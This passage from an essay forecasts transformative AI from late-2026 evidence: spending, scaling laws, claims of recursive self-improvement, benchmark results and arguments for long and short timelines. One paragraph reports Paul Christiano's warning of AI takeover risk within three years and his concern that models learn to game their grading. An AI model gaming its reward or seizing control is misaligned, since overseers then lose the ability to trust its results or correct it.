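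## What this means for forecasts of transformative AI

Demand might produce transformative AI through spending. Customers and investors fund developers, who spend the money on chips, researchers and data, and models have become more capable as those inputs have grown. Fuel producers and robot makers also had money, but neither had a record of getting steadily better results by spending more. Transformative AI would do most human work, including work that AI still does poorly, so a forecaster has to judge how far the pattern of more spending and better results will extend to that work.

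### What the money buys

Google expected to spend about $200 billion on AI data centres and related equipment in 2026, and more in 2027, according to 鲍's Chinese account of a summer conference at Berkeley, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. The 2026 figure is about twice what McKinsey thought the whole driverless vehicle industry had spent by 2022. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, admitted at the conference that AI revenue could not yet support such spending.

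Revenue has grown quickly, though. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. For example, if a company that starts with 90 percent of revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and its rival grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

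Developers could raise so much partly because they could show what more computing power would do. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues measured how a language model's loss changes with the computing power used to train it. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They found that loss *L* fell with computing power *C* roughly as

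L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20. The gains were predictable but small, and no one could have kept paying for them indefinitely.

Kaplan attributes recent growth in capability mainly to better algorithms rather than bigger training runs, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of an essay he published on December 4. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

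Money therefore pays for attempts to find better methods, whose results are harder to predict than the effect of a larger training run. Some of the improvement comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the split may differ at the frontier. Some designs help mostly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a design improves efficiency by 10 percent at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. To the extent that real designs behave this way, a company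 that stops buying chips also gets less from its algorithms, although Davidson guesses that the effect is small.

### Why the trend is hard to extend

Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. But loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks rose from 130 to 140.5, as 机器之心 reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than its o3 model, but scored 137 on that index to o3's 149.

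OpenAI's pretraining loss has also started falling faster than its old trend. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Measured capabilities have sped up much less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

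Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI has equal units as temperature does, so ten points near the top of an index may represent much more or much less improvement than ten points near the bottom. This makes it risky to forecast the arrival of transformative AI by extending a trend line to some score.

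### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. If this works well, progress could continue with much less additional human labour, and extrapolating from past trends would underestimate its speed.

Google DeepMind made two seemingly conflicting statements in the autumn of 2026 about whether AI is speeding up AI research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) added that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini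 releases* (2026) reported that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both statements can be true, because AI can help with many steps without making the whole process much faster. Kavukcuoglu described AI assisting researchers but, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, did not claim that the loop runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but frequent releases are weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release several versions of similar work. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from an assessment of the whole research process, although the company was assessing itself.

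Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic. METR had unusual access for a nonprofit evaluator when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

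The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. METR attributed 80 percent of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. One model he uses is

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research computing. In this model, progress doubles, with the added labour contributing a factor of about 1.46 and the new chips about 1.37. An observer who overlooked the chips would credit AI with the whole gain. Investors' money bought those chips, so part of what looks like self-improvement is the ordinary effect of demand.

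### The warning signs applied to AI

No AI system does most human work at any price, so transformative AI has no working example, though parts of it do. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). That result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. Computers can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

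The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered the same $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000, while the methods for working on the problem changed.

Developers can't fully explain why a model succeeds or fails, which matters most where good measurements are scarce.

The speed of feedback most clearly separates the areas where AI progress has accelerated from those where it has not. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures, and on those, models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. On the fourth, models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration,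 but there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Research on AI safety contains both kinds of work. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues) reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), published the same month, tested whether models can pick the better of two research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, so the best model was barely distinguishable from luck. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang) reported that two newer models scored near chance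 and one below it. This is one small test, and experts disagree about proposals too, but it gives no sign that the skills behind the proofs carry over to judging which research is worth doing.

Some jobs require more reliability than others. A mathematician can discard ninety-nine bad proofs and keep the hundredth, but a nurse can't treat patients that way. An AI could be worth a great deal even if it is only reliable enough for jobs that tolerate frequent errors, so revenue can grow long before AI can do most work.

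Automating physical work still depends on advances outside language modelling, including better robot hands and a way to record touch. AI developers also only partly control progress on chips and electricity supply.

Demonstrations are easier to verify in mathematics than in other fields. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs came with versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step, so anyone can confirm them. Laboratories' demonstrations of office or household work still need published failure rates.

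Forecasts of human-level AI have been much too early before. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Current forecasters have better evidence than Simon, and some have named dates close enough to check soon.

鲍 writes that recursive self-improvement is rapidly replacing AGI as the AI industry's favourite goal. An AI that improves AI could still be unable to run a hospital ward or build a house. If developers count any help with research as "recursive self-improvement", they can declare the new goal met without bringing transformative AI much closer.

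Finally, buyers often can't judge the quality of what they get. A company can test a program, but it may take years to learn whether an AI's business strategy or research plan was any good.

### Three arguments for long timelines

The post *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* argues that AGI should take much longer to develop than driverless cars. Machines took a long time to learn to drive, despite huge investment and millions of people who can demonstrate it, and driving is only one task, whereas AGI would be able to do nearly everything.

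The driving analogy is right about rare situations, which many jobs have, and about how little an impressive demonstration proves. But its older premise that driverless cars never arrived is now false, because Waymo's service works, although it came late and in a narrower form. Driving is also a poor model for work that an AI can attempt privately and check before anyone relies on it. The 2026 proofs refute, for mathematics, the sceptics' frequent claim that language models can't produce original research because they only recombine their training data.

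Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a more explicit argument in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They required AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. They then listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones held. Five are technical or industrial:

| Condition by 2043 | Their estimate | Evidence in late 2026 |
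|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | Much stronger for mathematics and code, unproven for all work |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | True where software can check answers, unproven where feedback is slow |
| Running costs below $25 an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Nearly met in at least one large software project |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
| Enormous growth in chips and power | 46% | Under way, but the amount needed is uncertain |

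The other five conditions are that regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and economic depression don't derail the work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave these conditions probabilities of 70, 90, 70, 90 and 95 percent, respectively. The probabilities of all ten conditions multiply to about 0.4 percent.

The 16 percent estimate for cost has held up worst. By Jarred Sumner's figures, the Bun port cost about $27 in AI charges for each hour of work it replaced, assuming an engineer works 2,000 hours a year. This figure depends on his guess of how long the port would have taken without AI, leaves out his own time, and comes from a task that suits AI unusually well. Even so, 16 percent now looks far too low for work done on a computer.

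Because the forecast multiplies ten numbers, small revisions change it a lot. If the five estimates in the table become 95, 90, 80, 60 and 70 percent (invented values that leave the robot estimate alone), the result rises from 0.4 to about 11 percent. For someone who cares only about work done on a computer, dropping the robot condition raises it to 18 percent. Critics also object that the conditions depend on each other. Once someone has the right algorithms, investors will pay for far more chips, so the estimate for chips should be high if the first condition is met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their estimates to allow for this, but people find it hard to imagine several successes in a row and adjust their estimates enough. Their method is still useful because it forces a forecaster to say which condition will fail, and robots and slow feedback remain good answers.

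Narayanan and Kapoor reach long timelines another way in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite survey evidence that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

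Those figures are old, and revenue has since grown several-fold, so people are clearly using AI more. Their main argument still holds because it concerns deployment. Even if an AI can prove theorems, a hospital still has to reorganise its work to use it. The best reply starts from the Mechanize essay's expectation that AI will replace whole workers rather than assist them. If so, a company could put an AI in an existing job without much redesign, just as it hires a new employee. That would speed up deployment, but the reply assumes that the hard capability has already arrived.

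### The case for short timelines

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." Forbes Australia reported the lecture in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is why he thinks powerful AI would be dangerous, but his three-year forecast also depends on his view that AI powerful enough to take over could arrive that soon.

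Others have given dates for recursive self-improvement, a milestone along the way. At the Berkeley conference, 鲍 reports, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it might come in 2027 or 2028. Sekhon expected it within a few years but said that current technology was far from allowing AI to redesign itself independently. All three work for companies that benefit when investors believe it is near, but they also see unreleased models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, so anyone who judges AI by public products is somewhat behind.

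The argument for short timelines is that if AI can take over AI research, it might then solve the problems it is still bad at, including robotics. This research consists largely of writing code and running experiments, which give fast, measurable results. But researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and the *TASTE* results suggest that AI is poor at this.

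Both sides could be partly right. Developers may be able to replace good judgment with a huge number of small, quick experiments, as they did in coding. But large experiments use scarce chips, and a mistaken idea about safety may pass every quick test. If laboratories can show that AI chooses large experiments as well as their best researchers do, and that this speeds up overall progress, short timelines will become much more plausible. If AI writes nearly all the code for several years but overall progress barely speeds up, the sceptics will have the better case.

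### How to count demand only once

Demand for AI is strong, investment is enormous, computing power is growing, and capability is rising. Each of the last three is largely a result of the one before, so a forecaster can easily count the same evidence four times by treating them all as separate reasons to expect transformative AI.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, or odds of 1 to 19. She judges that strong demand is 1.5 times as likely if arrival is near as if it isn't, heavy investment 3 times as likely, and rapid progress 6 times as likely (all invented numbers). Multiplying the three factors gives 27, which raises her probability to 59 percent. If demand and investment matter only because they produced the progress, she should use only the factor of 6, which gives 24 percent.

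Demand is still a legitimate reason to expect future inputs to grow. A forecaster can keep this separate by first estimating how much more computing the capability needs, counting improvements in algorithms as extra computing, and then asking how fast money can supply it. The table assumes that a 1,000-fold increase would be enough, and every figure in it is invented.

| Funding | Yearly growth in computing | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years needed |
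|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 3-fold | 6-fold | 2.4 |
| Stalls, but algorithms improve as before | 1.2-fold | 6-fold | 3.5 |
| Stalls, and researchers run fewer experiments | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 7.9 |

The number of years is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the combined yearly growth. Demand affects the growth rates, and therefore the date, but provides no information about the 1,000. If the true figure is a million, every answer doubles. If no amount of computing would give current methods the missing ability, the calculation doesn't apply.

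A forecaster who starts from Davidson's model and counts trials by computing power has already included the money spent on computers, so high spending by AI companies is not a reason to raise the result again.

Investors' confidence is especially easy to misuse as evidence. Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's capital spending. If companies are spending because they expect recursive self-improvement, citing the spending as evidence for it repeats their forecast. The investors may know something that outsiders don't, but then the forecaster needs that information rather than how much they spent.

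### The autumn 2026 sell-off as a test

If money drives progress, a lasting fall in funding should slow it. A fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026 came close to testing this. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 percent to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

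However, AI companies can still raise money after share prices drop. Two weeks after the November 5 fall, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Companies had also ordered many of their chips and started many of their data centres long before the sell-off, so any slowdown in research would come well after the market fell.

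The sell-off is also weak evidence about the technical barrier. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed investors' worries about financing, returns on spending and political resistance to data centres. Over the same weeks, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Lowering a forecast because shares had fallen would have repeated the mistake of people who dismissed driverless cars in 2022.

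Testing whether demand determines the pace of AI progress by funding research would require a fall in spending on research computing that lasted at least a year. Forecasters should write down beforehand what they expect. If capability then slowed across several laboratories, that would support the view. If it kept rising almost as fast, the likelier cause would be better algorithms or AI's own contribution to research, and forecasters should give future demand less weight when predicting when transformative AI will arrive. Comparing fields would also help, since robotics, which needs machines and people to operate them, might slow before mathematics does.

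Deliberate delays could make the result misleading. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. If several laboratories slowed down for such reasons while funding was also falling, forecasters could wrongly attribute the slowdown to a shortage of money or a technical barrier.
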